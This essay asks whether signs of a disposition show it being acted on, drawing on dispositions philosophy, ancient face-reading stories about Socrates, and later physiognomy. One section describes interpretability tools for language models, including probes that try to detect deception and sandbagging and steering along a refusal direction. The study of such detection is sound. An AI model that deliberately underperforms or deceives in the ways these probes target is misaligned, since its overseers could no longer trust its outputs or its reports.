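# Whether signs of a disposition show that it is being acted on: faces, brains and the internals of language models

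## Three steps from a sign to an act

People have long tried to read character from outward marks. Physiognomists studied faces, and in an ancient story one of them, Zopyrus, finds vices in the face of Socrates. Neuroscientists later turned to brain scans, and researchers now also examine the numbers that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, computes while it processes text. In each case an observer finds a *sign*, a measurable mark that serves as evidence of something else, and concludes that a person or program tends towards lust, violence or deceit. Often the observer also wants to know whether that tendency is causing what the person or program is doing now, which takes separate evidence to establish.

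Suppose a blood test identifies quick-tempered people with few mistakes, and Anna, a bus driver, tests positive. To infer from this that she is shouting at a passenger right now, we would have to assume that the test is right about her temper, that something has made her angry in the last few minutes, and that she is expressing her anger by shouting. She could be angry and bite her lip instead, or the passenger could get off at the next stop before she says anything.

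The first step is to infer from the sign that Anna has a *disposition*, a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. She has it even when she is asleep. The second is to infer from the disposition that she is in an *aroused state*, in which something has triggered the disposition and it is now pushing her to act, whether or not she does. The third is to infer from the aroused state that she acts. Philosophers call the act the disposition's *manifestation*, the behaviour in which the disposition shows itself when nothing prevents it. Even a very good blood test is direct evidence only of whether Anna has a quick temper.

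### Masks and finks

One simple theory ties a disposition closely to behaviour by treating it as only a fact about what would happen. On this theory, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if somebody struck it. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed this account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the simple conditional analysis. Even then, a fragile glass may sit on a shelf for a century without breaking, because nobody strikes it. The problems for the theory came from cases in which somebody does strike the glass.

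Suppose somebody wraps the glass in packing material and then strikes it. The glass doesn't break, because the packing blocks the process that would otherwise lead from the blow to the breakage. Its molecular structure is unchanged, and it is still fragile. Mark Johnston called something like this packing a masker (a *mask*, for short), and Alexander Bird called it an antidote. Bird's *Antidotes all the way down* (2004) describes a manifestation as the joint result of the properties of the object that underlie the disposition, which he calls its causal basis, and some further conditions, mostly in the surroundings. A mask interferes with the surroundings. For example, arsenic is still a poison in the stomach of someone who has taken dimercaprol, a drug that counteracts it.

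Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, discusses a case of Bird's that is closer to a temptation. A pile of uranium is above critical mass, so the trigger for a chain reaction is present. When radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism inserts boron rods, which absorb the radiation. The uranium is still as disposed to chain-react as before, and its radioactivity has already begun to rise, but the chain reaction does not follow.

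C. B. Martin's "electro-fink" (1994) works differently. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin's machine detects the touch and makes a dead wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The untouched wire is therefore dead, yet it would conduct if a conductor touched it. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire dead when a conductor touches it, so no current flows. The wire loses its disposition in exactly the conditions that would have revealed it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls such a disposition finkish.

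It is fair to object that if the machine needs even a moment to act, the wire is live and touching a conductor for that moment, so current should flow. Lewis replies that many dispositions take time to manifest. The trigger starts a process, such as a build-up of charge, of tiny cracks or of vexation, and the manifestation comes only when the process is complete. If the disposition disappears part-way through, the process stops. He changes the example so that the manifestation is a current large and long enough to electrocute someone, and a quick circuit-breaker can cut the current off before then. The term "aroused state" refers to the stage between trigger and completion, and this stage is why there are three inferences to count rather than the two that the simple theory allows.

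A mask and a fink differ in what a second inspection would find. The packed glass is still fragile after the blow, but the wire is dead during the touch. A reading of the wire taken a minute earlier was correct then but is now out of date.

Not everyone accepts these descriptions. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen argue that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, argues similarly about finks. He agrees that the wire on the reverse cycle is live, but says it is not disposed to conduct when touched, because the machine will prevent it from conducting. This dispute is about what disposition words mean, and it is sharper when the protection is inside the thing itself, as a person's self-control is. It makes little difference to the inference from sign to act. A microscope would show the same molecules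 with or without the packing, and an observer who inferred from them that the glass had broken would be wrong on either account.

The inference can also fail in the other direction. Lewis imagines a Hater of Styrofoam who tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. Such a dish breaks when struck but is not fragile. Philosophers call the Hater a mimicker because he produces what looks like the manifestation of a disposition the dish does not have.

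Hájek also points out that a disposition can fail to show without any packing or sorcery. An ordinary fragile glass with a 90% chance of breaking when struck will survive one time in ten, and it is still fragile when it does. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman allow for this by counting a thing as having a disposition if it would show the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. The question about Anna then becomes how large the proportions are.

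### The inference in numbers

Write P(act | sign) for the probability that the act is happening, given that the observer has seen the sign. It breaks up as follows:

P(act | sign) = P(act | aroused, sign) × P(aroused | sign) + P(act | not aroused, sign) × P(not aroused | sign)

The first product covers acts that come from the aroused state, and anything that restrains a person lowers the first factor in that product. The second product covers acts with other causes, such as Anna shouting to warn a cyclist. P(aroused | sign) includes the step from sign to disposition, and it splits in the same way into a term for people who have the trait and a term for people who do not.

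The following numbers are invented. Of the drivers who test positive, 90% are quick-tempered, compared with 5% of those who test negative. (The 90% already accounts for how rare the trait is. Rarity causes great difficulty for detectors of deception.) In any minute of a shift, a quick-tempered driver has a 5% chance of being angry, and any other driver has a 1% chance. Drivers shout in 20% of the minutes when they are angry and 0.1% of the minutes when they are calm, whatever their blood test showed. For a driver who tests positive, the chance of being angry is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.046. The chance of shouting is then 0.2 × 0.046 + 0.001 × 0.954, or about 0.010.

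| Invented figures | Tests positive | Tests negative |
|---|---|---|
| Is quick-tempered | 90% | 5% |
| Is angry in a given minute | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Is shouting in a given minute | 1.0% | 0.34% |

The test is excellent evidence about temper, and a positive result triples the chance of shouting, but the chance that Anna is shouting now is still only 1%. A driver who tests positive shouts in about five of the 480 minutes in an eight-hour shift, and one who tests negative shouts in fewer than two. The test is of some use to a company that wants to know where complaints will come from, but almost none to a passenger at the bus stop. The passenger would do better to look at whether Anna is angry, since that alone raises the chance that she is shouting to 20%.

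Real data on the step from trait to momentary state show a similar pattern. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.33 for momentary forms of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as how extraverted a person is being at a given moment. An intraclass correlation is the share of total variation that lies between people, so most of the variation here is within the same person over time. *How Stable, Really* reports that studies by Fleeson and Gallagher also found more variation within people than between them, but that a person's trait level still predicted their behaviour well at random single moments. These findings are compatible. If the trait is a person's true average, its correlation with their state at a single moment is the square root of the intraclass correlation, or roughly 0.42 to 0.57. Psychologists would call that a strong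 relation, but it leaves at least two thirds of the variation in momentary states unexplained.

The best everyday figures on the step from aroused state to act concern desire. Philosophers distinguish a standing desire, which a person has even while it plays no part in the mind, from an occurrent one, which is active at the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire adds that an occurrent desire need not control what a person does. Someone can be up and making breakfast while still longing for bed. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) measured how often people act on their desires. They had 205 adults carry beepers for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. Participants recorded how strong each desire was, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

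People acted on 69.6% of the desires they did not resist and 17.4% of those they did. They resisted 42% of their desires. The formula combines these rates as 0.58 × 0.696 + 0.42 × 0.174, or about 0.48, which matches the 48% of desires that participants acted on overall. An observer who knows only that a desire is present can therefore predict whether the person will act on it little better than chance, but one who also knows whether the person is resisting can predict it considerably better. Among resisted desires, strength made a smaller difference. Hofmann and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that people acted on 25.8% of those with the top rating, "irresistible", and 10.8% of the weakest. Their results also bear on the step from trait to arousal, because how often people reported desires had almost no correlation with any of the five personality traits in the study.

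People reported their own behavior, and eating part of a chocolate bar counted as giving in. Nearly half of the desires were for food, sleep or drink, so the 17% is not a sound estimate for violence.

### Signs that accompany and signs that cause

Hofmann and colleagues write that self-control *reduced* acting on desires from 70% to 17%, but they observed only a correlation between resisting and not acting. They did not assign people at random to resist, and participants may have inferred that they resisted partly from the fact that they did not act. A causal effect is plausible, but this design cannot establish it.

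A sign can predict an act without helping to produce it, as a barometer predicts a storm. The probability of a storm given a low needle, P(storm | needle low), is high, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring rain. Statisticians write P(storm | do(needle low)) for the probability of a storm after somebody *sets* the needle low, which is the same as if nobody had touched it. The needle and the storm share a cause, the air pressure. To find out whether a sign helps produce an act, somebody has to raise or lower the sign while leaving everything else alone, and see whether the behaviour changes.

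A mere correlate of a behaviour can be good enough for predicting it, as a barometer is for predicting the weather. But it stops working if circumstances change and it is no longer tied to the behaviour, and altering it does not change the behaviour. A successful intervention on a sign shows that the sign *can* affect behaviour, but not that it produced a particular act. Testing that means removing the sign on that occasion and seeing whether the act still happens. A cause can also be masked, which means that something else blocks its effect. For example, more uranium makes a chain reaction more likely, but not when boron rods are inserted.

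### The inside of a language model

Such experiments are difficult and often unethical to do on people, but they are routine on a language model if the researcher can read and overwrite the numbers inside it.

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. Training sets them, and they stay the same across conversations until someone trains the model again. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has about 8 billion weights. *Activations* are the intermediate results of the arithmetic. For each word or piece of a word, each of Llama's 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers. These numbers exist only while the model processes a text, and they differ from text to text.

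A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to an identifiable concept, flattery for instance. If h is the list of activations and d is the direction, then multiplying them entry by entry and adding up, written h · d, measures how strongly the feature is present. Finding the directions is the hard part, because a single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild h from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time:

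h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with almost every f equal to zero

The SAE learns features without being given a list of concepts. Researchers or another language model then name a feature by inspecting the texts that activate it most strongly, and the name may be wrong.

Researchers build a *probe* to detect a chosen concept, such as deception. They collect replies that they have labelled honest or deceptive, record the model's activations, and fit a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of those activations into a probability of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama's activations during role-played deception and then tested it on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Its score, the share of pairs in which it ranked the deceptive reply above the honest one, was 0.606, where guessing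 would give 0.5. A probe trained on the sandbagging examples scored 0.869, so the activations did contain the information, and the first probe had apparently relied on surface features of the role-play. Yoo and Skapars add that they did not test causes by removing the directions they had named and seeing how the running model changed.

*Steering* is that sort of test. The researcher replaces h with h + αd, where α sets the strength of the change and a negative α suppresses the feature, and compares what the model then writes. Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited by Yoo and Skapars, found that a single direction can mediate a model's refusals, a causal claim that no probe score can support. However, a very large α may produce activations that no ordinary text would, and the result is then weaker evidence about ordinary behaviour. An *activation verbalizer* (AV) turns activations into a description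 in words. It is the easiest of these tools to read, which is a hazard because a fluent description can be false, and researchers have to check it by other means.

The weights are the natural place to locate a language model's standing dispositions because they fit Lewis's description of a causal basis as a property that joins with the trigger to cause the response. Here the trigger is the input text and the response is the model's reply. The activations are the process in between, which something can divert before it is complete, so they are where one would look for an aroused state.

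Language models fit this scheme only loosely. Their weights are not sorted by disposition, and researchers generally cannot identify the ones responsible for deceit. Researchers learn about standing tendencies mostly by collecting activations and replies over many texts, so their evidence for a lasting tendency consists of momentary readings. An active feature also does not always amount to arousal. A feature for deceit may respond strongly while the model summarises a novel about a swindler, even if nothing in the model inclines it to lie.

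An instruction at the start of a conversation raises a different difficulty. It stays in the text and shapes all the activations after it, so the model can have a tendency that lasts for the whole conversation but that the same weights would not show under another instruction. Hájek notes that a match in a kitchen is disposed to light and an identical match in a vacuum is not, and he suggests that one may ascribe the disposition to the object and its environment as one system. For the model, that system is the weights together with the instruction.

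## Zopyrus reads the face of Socrates

Phaedo of Elis, a pupil of Socrates, wrote a dialogue called the *Zopyrus*. Only fragments survive, but the story of the face-reader who found vices in Socrates probably comes from it. Cicero, the Roman politician and philosopher, told it in the *Tusculan Disputations* of 45 BC and again in *On Fate* a year later.

In the second version, from Cicero's *De Fato* (translated by H. Rackham, 1942), Zopyrus claims to know anyone's whole character from the body, eyes, face and forehead. He says Socrates is stupid and slow because Socrates has no hollows above his collarbones, and explains that those parts are blocked up. He adds that Socrates is a womaniser, and Alcibiades roars with laughter.

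Cicero does not explain why Alcibiades laughed. In Plato's *Symposium*, Alcibiades says that when he was young and handsome he spent a night under the same cloak as Socrates, hoping to seduce him, but nothing more happened than if he had slept beside his father. He may have laughed because Socrates was so hard to tempt, or because Zopyrus mentioned women.

Socrates gives no answer in that version, but he does in the *Tusculan Disputations*, which Standard Ebooks publishes in English. There Zopyrus attributes many vices to Socrates in front of a gathering, and the others laugh because they have never seen them in him. Socrates defends Zopyrus, saying that his own vices were natural but that he had overcome them by reason.

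Alexander of Aphrodisias gives a third version in his own *On Fate*, which the French national library's catalogue entry *Traité du destin* dates to between 198 and 209. Later antiquity regarded him as the exemplary commentator on Aristotle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexander of Aphrodisias*. His Socrates says he would have been the man Zopyrus described, as far as his nature went, if training in philosophy had not made him better than his nature.

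Socrates therefore accepts the inference from his face to a disposition and rejects the inference from the disposition to his conduct. But his own word is the only evidence in the story that Zopyrus was right about anything. What his friends had seen over the years fits just as well with Zopyrus being wrong. Drunkenness and lechery would have confirmed the reading, and Socrates's good behaviour and gracious answer confirm it too. If a face-reader can count every well-behaved client as having conquered a hidden vice, no client's behaviour can prove him wrong. A test would need evidence about Socrates's nature that came neither from his face nor from his good manners, such as how he behaved before he took up philosophy. Aristoxenus, a pupil of Aristotle, wrote that Socrates had a violent temper and strong sexual appetites, but he disliked Socrates and was born after Socrates's death.

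### Cicero's argument against fate

Cicero tells the story in *On Fate* while arguing against the Stoics, who held that everything results from an unbroken chain of earlier causes, which they called fate. His main opponent is Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BC.

Cicero grants that surroundings affect people. The thin air of Athens may sharpen the wits, and the heavy air of Thebes may make the Thebans stout and strong. But the air does not determine whether a student in Athens goes to hear Zeno or Theophrastus, or whether a Theban races at one festival rather than another. He accepts that the stars have some influence too, with the same limit.

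Cicero then imagines Chrysippus turning from climates to people. Some people like sweet things and others slightly bitter ones, and some are lustful, cruel or quick to anger while others recoil from such vices. Chrysippus argues that natures that differ so much must surely have different causes. Cicero accepts this too, but denies that the causes of people's inclinations are therefore the causes of their decisions and impulses to act. His examples are Socrates and Stilpo, a philosopher of Megara. Stilpo's own friends wrote that he was fond of drink and women, but that nobody ever saw him drunk or saw any sign of lust in him. Cicero concludes that natural causes may give rise to such vices, but that getting rid of them depends on "will, effort, training".

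The examples refute the claim that a lustful nature is enough by itself to produce a lustful life, since neither man lived one and a single genuine counterexample would do. Stupidity fits the argument less well than lust. A few lines earlier Cicero admits that it is not up to us whether we are sharp or dull, so he can hardly claim that Socrates trained away the dullness that Zopyrus inferred from the area above his collarbones. Zopyrus was presumably just wrong about the dullness.

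Chrysippus can accept all this, because will, effort and training may have earlier causes too. Socrates grew up in a city full of argument and had a mind that took to it. If these things led him to philosophy, fate gave him both his bad inclinations and the means to overcome them. Later in the same work, Cicero reports that Chrysippus gave the same answer to people who thought that fate makes effort pointless. If a sick man is fated to recover, he is also fated to call the doctor. Chrysippus also compared a person to a cylinder, which needs a push to start moving but rolls because it is round. In the same way, something outside us prompts us, and we respond according to our character. A trained Socrates and an untrained one would respond differently to the same temptation, as the story requires, and both responses would still have earlier causes.

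Cicero objects that if our decisions had natural and antecedent causes, nothing would be in our power. This assumes the point in dispute, because Chrysippus holds that an act is in our power when it comes about through our own assent, whatever made us the kind of people who would assent to it.

In the chapters after his discussion of Zopyrus (translated into French in *Traité du destin*, 1870), Alexander objects that fire also acts from its own nature when it heats something, and nobody thinks that heating is up to the fire. Acting from one's nature is therefore not enough to make an action up to the agent. Human beings also have reason, which lets them examine how a thing appears to them and refuse it, and they often turn away from something sweet while appetite still draws them towards it.

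The Stoics reply that if a person could act in either of two ways in exactly the same circumstances, the act would have no cause. Alexander answers that the person is the cause. Nobody looks beyond earth's own weight for the reason it falls, and he thinks nobody should look beyond the human being for the cause of a choice.

This answer is incomplete. Earth always falls, but Alexander's person sometimes chooses what is honourable and sometimes what is pleasant. "The person did it" is equally true both times, so it cannot explain the difference. If upbringing and training explain it, the choice is part of a chain of causes, as Chrysippus held. If nothing explains it, the good choice looks more like luck than an achievement of philosophy. Alexander's own comparison also counts against him. He likens a human being's power to originate action to a ball's property of rolling down a slope, but a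 few chapters later he cites round bodies on slopes as things nobody would punish for moving.

Philosophers still disagree about whether freedom is compatible with such a chain of causes, but Zopyrus would go wrong about how Socrates behaves either way. Suppose Chrysippus is right, and causes had settled everything Socrates would do before he was born. The chain would still include his training, which left no mark on his neck, and Zopyrus could see only the causes that show in the body.

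### Rooted out or held down

Cicero describes what philosophy did to the vices in different ways. Study, he writes, had tamed and suppressed Stilpo's nature (*edomitam et conpressam*), which suggests that some of it remained. A few lines later, discussing Socrates, he writes of vices that can be torn out by the root and removed completely (*extirpari et funditus tolli*). In the *Tusculan Disputations* his word is *deiecta*, "thrown down", which Romans used both for knocking somebody over and for driving an occupier off his land. An English translator can therefore write either that Socrates beat his vices or that he cast them out. Smith, in *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology* (1890), chose "overcome", which keeps the ambiguity.

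Complete removal of the vices suits Cicero's argument in the *Tusculan Disputations* against the Peripatetics, Aristotle's followers, who held that anger and desire are natural and useful and need only cutting back. In Book IV, he compares someone who sets limits to a vice with a man who throws himself off the cliff of Leucate and expects to stop when he likes. He also maintains that the passions rest on opinion and are voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with Socrates having been born with his vices. He responds by comparing minds to bodies, which can be prone to a particular illness, and says that such minds can be cured, as Socrates's was. But a patient who has recovered may still be prone to the illness, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Socrates removed his vices completely or remained prone to them.

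Phaedo, who was probably the first to write the story, may have thought that nobody can eliminate non-rational desires. Boys-Stones argues this in *Phaedo of Elis and Plato on the Soul*, chiefly from the fragments of the *Zopyrus*, and also argues that Phaedo took these desires to be by-products of the body and reason to be distinct from them. However, the emperor Julian, who lived more than seven centuries after Phaedo, reported that Phaedo thought philosophy could purify anyone of any habit or desire, though Julian may have been repeating a slogan.

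If philosophy removed Socrates's vices, Zopyrus's reading is out of date, like the earlier reading of Martin's wire. Socrates still has the neck he was born with, but no longer the disposition it indicated. If philosophy only restrains the vices, Zopyrus is still right about the disposition, but anyone who predicts debauchery from it is wrong about the conduct. Socrates's own reason would then mask the disposition. A case is an *override* when an agent's own reason, will or some competing process stops an aroused disposition from becoming an act.

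We can't tell from Socrates's good conduct which of these happened, because he behaves well in both cases. It would help to watch him when his reason is weakest. Plato suggests such a test in the *Republic*, where he writes that lawless desires wake while the reasoning part of the soul sleeps. In some people, he says, law and reason have removed these desires or left only a few weak ones, while in others they remain numerous and strong. Socrates's dreams would therefore be evidence. His behaviour when drunk would be too, but in the *Symposium* Alcibiades says that nobody has ever seen Socrates drunk, however much he drank. This is weak evidence that the desires were removed, though he may just have tolerated alcohol well.

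Plato's *Charmides* suggests the opposite. In it, Socrates says he glimpsed inside a beautiful young man's cloak, went up in flames and was beside himself, then discussed temperance with him. If that happened, he was aroused and did not act on it. But the *Charmides* and the *Symposium* are both literary portraits by an admirer, so neither is strong evidence of how Socrates felt.

Bion of Borysthenes, a philosopher of the third century BC, joked about the same dilemma. In the translation on the classics website Sententiae Antiquae, he says that Socrates was stupid if he desired Alcibiades and resisted, and did nothing impressive if he felt no desire. The second point is fair, because nobody can exercise self-control over a desire he does not have. Aristotle, though, would have admired a man without the bad desire more than one who had to master it.

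### What a body can show

Physiognomists needed rules that connect bodily marks with traits. At the end of the *Prior Analytics* (II.27), Aristotle asks what would have to be true for such a rule to support a valid inference. He has just discussed signs in general. If every woman with milk has conceived, a woman's milk can serve as proof that she has conceived. Paleness doesn't prove that a woman is pregnant, even if all pregnant women are pale, because other people are pale too.

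Aristotle writes that character can be read from the body if one grants that natural affections, such as anger and desire, change the body and the soul together, and that each affection has one sign and each sign one affection. Suppose, in his example, that courage is the affection proper to lions and that its sign is large extremities. Other animals, including some human beings, may also have large extremities. One could then argue that whatever has large extremities is brave, this man has large extremities, and so this man is brave. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false if even one coward, of any species, has large extremities.

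Aristotle also points out that lions are generous as well as brave, so a physiognomist who finds two bodily marks in all of them cannot tell which mark goes with which trait. His solution is to look at a species whose members can have one trait without the other. If some man is brave but not generous, and has large extremities but not the other mark, then large extremities are the sign of courage in lions too. This method is sound and resembles an experiment that varies one thing at a time, but Aristotle does not claim that anyone has found a mark that passes this test.

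Aristotle's most relevant remark for the case of Socrates is a passing one about music. He writes that learning music perhaps changes a person's soul, but that this change is not one of the affections natural to us. He ties bodily signs only to the natural affections. If philosophy changes a person as music does, by teaching and practice, there is no reason to expect the change to show in the face, which will go on showing what was there before.

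Zopyrus's reading was competent by the standards of ancient physiognomy. The *Physiognomonics* is a treatise traditionally attributed to Aristotle, though a member of his school probably wrote it in the fourth or third century BC. It contains a rule close to the one Zopyrus uses: people whose collarbone region is closed in are dull, because movements from the senses cannot easily get through. It also treats a snub nose as a sign of lust, by comparison with deer, and thick lips with the upper one hanging over the lower as a sign of stupidity, by comparison with asses and monkeys. Xenophon and Plato both gave Socrates a snub nose, and Xenophon also gave him thick lips.

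The treatise is cautious about judging character from facial expressions. Some physiognomists, it reports, had worked only from the expressions that go with anger, fear or sexual excitement, and took a person who habitually wears such a look to have the matching character. The treatise objects that the brave and the shameless look alike although their characters are far apart. It also objects that expressions change. A gloomy man sometimes has a pleasant day and looks cheerful, and a cheerful man in grief looks gloomy, so an observer who meets either of them on the wrong day will mistake a mood for a character. The treatise therefore favours combining many signs, including build, skin, hair, voice and movement. It warns that even then physiognomy cannot detect a doctor or a lyre-player, because acquiring knowledge changes none of the signs.

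Fixed features and passing expressions are evidence for different things. A snub nose looks the same whether or not its owner is tempted, so at best it is a sign of a standing disposition and can't show that the disposition is aroused. A flushed face or a stare comes and goes with the feeling, which makes it worse evidence about character, for the reasons the treatise gives, but better evidence about what the person is about to do. Zopyrus relied on fixed features. Even if everything he said about Socrates's nature was true, he had no evidence that Socrates was feeling lust that day, though someone who had watched Socrates's eyes when Charmides came in would have had some.

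### The wise man and the stars

In the Middle Ages the story often circulated with the physician Hippocrates in Socrates's place, and Albert the Great, who taught Thomas Aquinas, knew it in that form. Aquinas takes up the underlying question in connection with astrology. In the *Summa Theologiae* (Part I, question 115, article 4), which he wrote in the 1260s, he asks whether the heavenly bodies cause human actions. One objection he answers is that astrologers often make true predictions about wars and other human affairs, so the stars seem to cause what people do.

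Aquinas accepts that astrologers' predictions often succeed. He believes that the stars act on bodies, and so can indirectly stir up the imagination and the passions, which depend on bodily organs. A disturbed imagination directly disturbs the intellect, which works with what the imagination supplies. Passions incline the will, but it can follow them or refuse. Aquinas notes that astrologers themselves say the wise man rules the stars. But most people follow their passions and only a few are wise enough to resist, so astrologers are usually right, especially when they predict in general terms. They may fail in a particular case, because nothing prevents a man from resisting by his free will.

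Aquinas's account of the will has a weak point. If the stars can disturb a person's thinking, and people decide based on what they think, then the stars seem to influence the will too. Elsewhere in the *Summa* he concedes that passion sometimes takes away the use of reason altogether, as in madness, and that such a person is carried along like an animal. He holds that the will can still refuse where some reason remains. On this view, a person can temporarily lose the ability to resist.

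The point about prediction does not depend on astrology. Suppose that something inclines 10,000 men to quarrel on a certain day, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of resisting, independently of the rest. About 9,000 will quarrel, and the total will almost certainly fall between 8,900 and 9,100. An astrologer can therefore safely predict widespread quarrelling. If he picks one man at random and predicts that this man will quarrel, he has a nine-in-ten chance of being right. Predictions about individuals can thus be useful even though any individual can resist, but they are never certain, and they are least reliable for people who are known to resist. A friend who knew how Socrates usually behaved could predict his behaviour far better than someone who knew only the average for men with similar facial features.

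Aquinas gives no figures to support his claim that most people follow their passions. In the beeper study by Hofmann and colleagues, people acted on slightly under half of their desires, though some of these, such as wanting a snack, were mild. If the share for some passion were that low, the astrologer could still predict totals for a large group well, but a prediction about one man would be little better than a coin toss.

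### Nietzsche's retelling

Friedrich Nietzsche retells the story to attack Socrates in "The Problem of Socrates", a chapter of *Twilight of the Idols* (1889). He begins with how ugly Socrates was and calls ugliness almost a refutation among the Greeks. He cites criminologists of his own day for the claim that the typical criminal is ugly, and asks whether Socrates was a typical criminal. In his version, the face-reader is an unnamed foreigner passing through Athens who tells Socrates that he is a monster harbouring every vice and bad craving, and Socrates merely answers, "You know me, sir!"

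Nietzsche at first quotes only half of the reply. Several sections later he gives the rest, in which Socrates adds that he became master of all his cravings. By then Nietzsche has presented this mastery as a symptom of decadence. He argues that the instincts of Socrates, like those of many Athenians, were in anarchy. Each drive wanted to be a tyrant, and Socrates made reason a stronger tyrant to control them. In Nietzsche's account, people followed Socrates because they had the same illness and he seemed to have the cure. But Nietzsche defines decadence as having to fight one's instincts. He writes that in a healthy life happiness and instinct are the same thing, and that philosophers who fight their decadence change only how it shows.

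Nietzsche clearly thinks that Socrates restrained his vices and did not remove them. If he is right, the strong effort Socrates needed is evidence of a strong disposition to vice. Nietzsche also claims that needing such effort shows a sick life, but that is a judgement about what health is, and the story cannot support it. Someone who agrees with Cicero that Stilpo's friends were praising him can accept every fact Nietzsche mentions and admire Socrates more because of them.

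Nietzsche's use of the face is weaker still. On his account, a healthy man and a decadent one who has mastered himself may behave equally well, so we can't tell them apart by their conduct. Besides the confession, his evidence that Socrates was a decadent is Socrates' passion for argument, which any philosopher would share, and his ugliness, which criminologists had supposedly shown to be a sign of a criminal nature.

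## Reading character from faces, from Lavater to machine learning

The criminologists Nietzsche cited belonged to a revival of face-reading that began about a century earlier with Johann Caspar Lavater, a pastor in Zurich. Lavater published his *Physiognomische Fragmente* in four volumes between 1775 and 1778. Mayer, in *Der französische Lavater*, calls it the first comprehensive attempt to give an empirical basis to an art that many people dismissed as superstition. The work was controversial from the start, and publishers kept issuing new editions and translations for decades.

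Lavater held that a person's outer form directly expresses their character. He considered facial features "letters of the divine alphabet", as the MoneyMuseum in Zurich reports, and thought people could learn to measure and decipher them. He argued that everybody already judges by appearances. Dagognet (2025), in *The Half-Error of Physiognomy*, quotes Lavater's example of a farmer who looks at the colour and size of an ear of corn and predicts how it will grow. Lavater also argued that no two eggs, eels, lions or men are exactly alike, and that differences between faces must correspond to differences between minds.

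The farmer's method works because he learns from each year's harvest where he was wrong. A face-reader who decides that a stranger is secretly cruel may never find out whether he was right. The argument from the variety of faces is even weaker, since no two people have the same fingerprints either, and nobody can tell from a fingerprint whether its owner is cruel.

Lavater distinguished physiognomy, the study of character at rest, from pathognomy, the study of passions in motion. He thought physiognomy had an advantage because people can fake an expression but not the shape of a forehead. But as Dagognet points out, Lavater also paid close attention to changing expressions and warned against the false precision of measuring fixed structures.

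### Lichtenberg on faces and circumstances

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, a physicist at Göttingen, had sketched faces and guessed at their meaning since childhood, including on visits to England. He wrote that this had given him a little knowledge of people and a distrust of all physiognomy. He attacked physiognomy in 1778 in *Über Physiognomik wider die Physiognomen*, part of which Elizabeth Tucker has translated as *On Physiognomy; Against the Physiognomists*.

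Lichtenberg distinguishes sharply between Lavater's two terms, physiognomy and pathognomy. Physiognomy means inferring the qualities of mind and heart from the form of the body, chiefly the face, while ignoring every passing sign of emotion. Pathognomy means reading those passing signs. He thinks pathognomy often works, because people everywhere show their passions in involuntary gestures, which most people understand well by the age of 25. The two overlap a little, since a frequent expression can leave a lasting crease. But passing signs are mainly evidence of an aroused state, rather than of the disposition that physiognomists claim to detect.

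Lichtenberg accepts that the mind leaves traces on the body. He writes that everything leaves traces, and that the cuts in a tin plate record every meal eaten from it. But he objects that the body stands between the soul and the rest of the world and shows the effects of both. He asks why nobody infers a cold winter, dirty nappies or a careless nurse from the shape of a nose. He adds that if a flat nose really meant malice, pressing a man's nose flat might be expected to make him malicious. He admits that this example is crude, but it makes the same point as pushing down the needle of a barometer, which doesn't change the weather.

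Circumstances affect conduct too. Lichtenberg writes that a man who ended on the gallows might have won honours with the same dispositions in a different situation. The physiognomist can answer that the hero and the crook both had great potential. Lichtenberg objects that this is vague, and says that with a hundred more such words he would predict the outcome of the American war. He wants to know what a man is, because almost anyone could have become almost anything. He thinks that avoiding everyone who might be dangerous in some circumstances would mean avoiding 99 people in 100. He also asks why Zopyrus saw the bad disposition in Socrates's face but missed the stronger power that corrected it.

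Lichtenberg offers two examples from the London of his day. The actor James Quin said of his colleague Charles Macklin that if this man was not a villain, God did not write a legible hand. But in 1775 a judge publicly praised Macklin for his generosity to enemies who had tried to ruin him. William Dodd, a preacher with a very engaging manner, was hanged for forgery in 1777. These cases refute the claim that a face never misleads, but not the claim that faces indicate character on average.

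Lichtenberg wrote that if we could reliably say that one villain in ten had a certain look, we could calculate characters as we calculate mortality. But he doubted that anyone could say in a particular case who was a villain, and thought it close to madness to condemn a man for resembling someone a small town considered a villain. He also complained that physiognomists had turned the profile of Africans into a picture of stupidity after comparing slaves and sailors with a student of literature. A face-reader who compares such different groups may be detecting differences in how they live. Both objections apply to research that computer scientists published more than two centuries later.

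### Hegel on the deed

G. W. F. Hegel took up Lichtenberg's attack in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), also translated as *Phenomenology of Spirit*. In the part on "observing reason", he examines attempts to understand the mind by looking for laws that connect it with something observable. He discusses physiognomy, which is based on the face, and then phrenology, which is based on the skull.

Hegel first explains why we watch a person's face to see whether they are serious about what they are doing. A person acts by speaking and working, but no longer controls the act once it is finished. Other people can distort it, and the person may have meant it to mislead or been too clumsy to do what they intended. An observer who doubts the act therefore looks for something that stays with the person, such as a tone of voice, handwriting or a look.

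This is reasonable, but a look is only a sign. A feeling can appear in more than one look, several feelings can share a look, and people can change their expressions at will. Hegel argues that physiognomy also mistakes an inner intention or capacity for the real person and treats the act as inessential. Its aim, he writes, is to identify "the capacity to be a murderer, a thief" rather than the actual murderer or thief.

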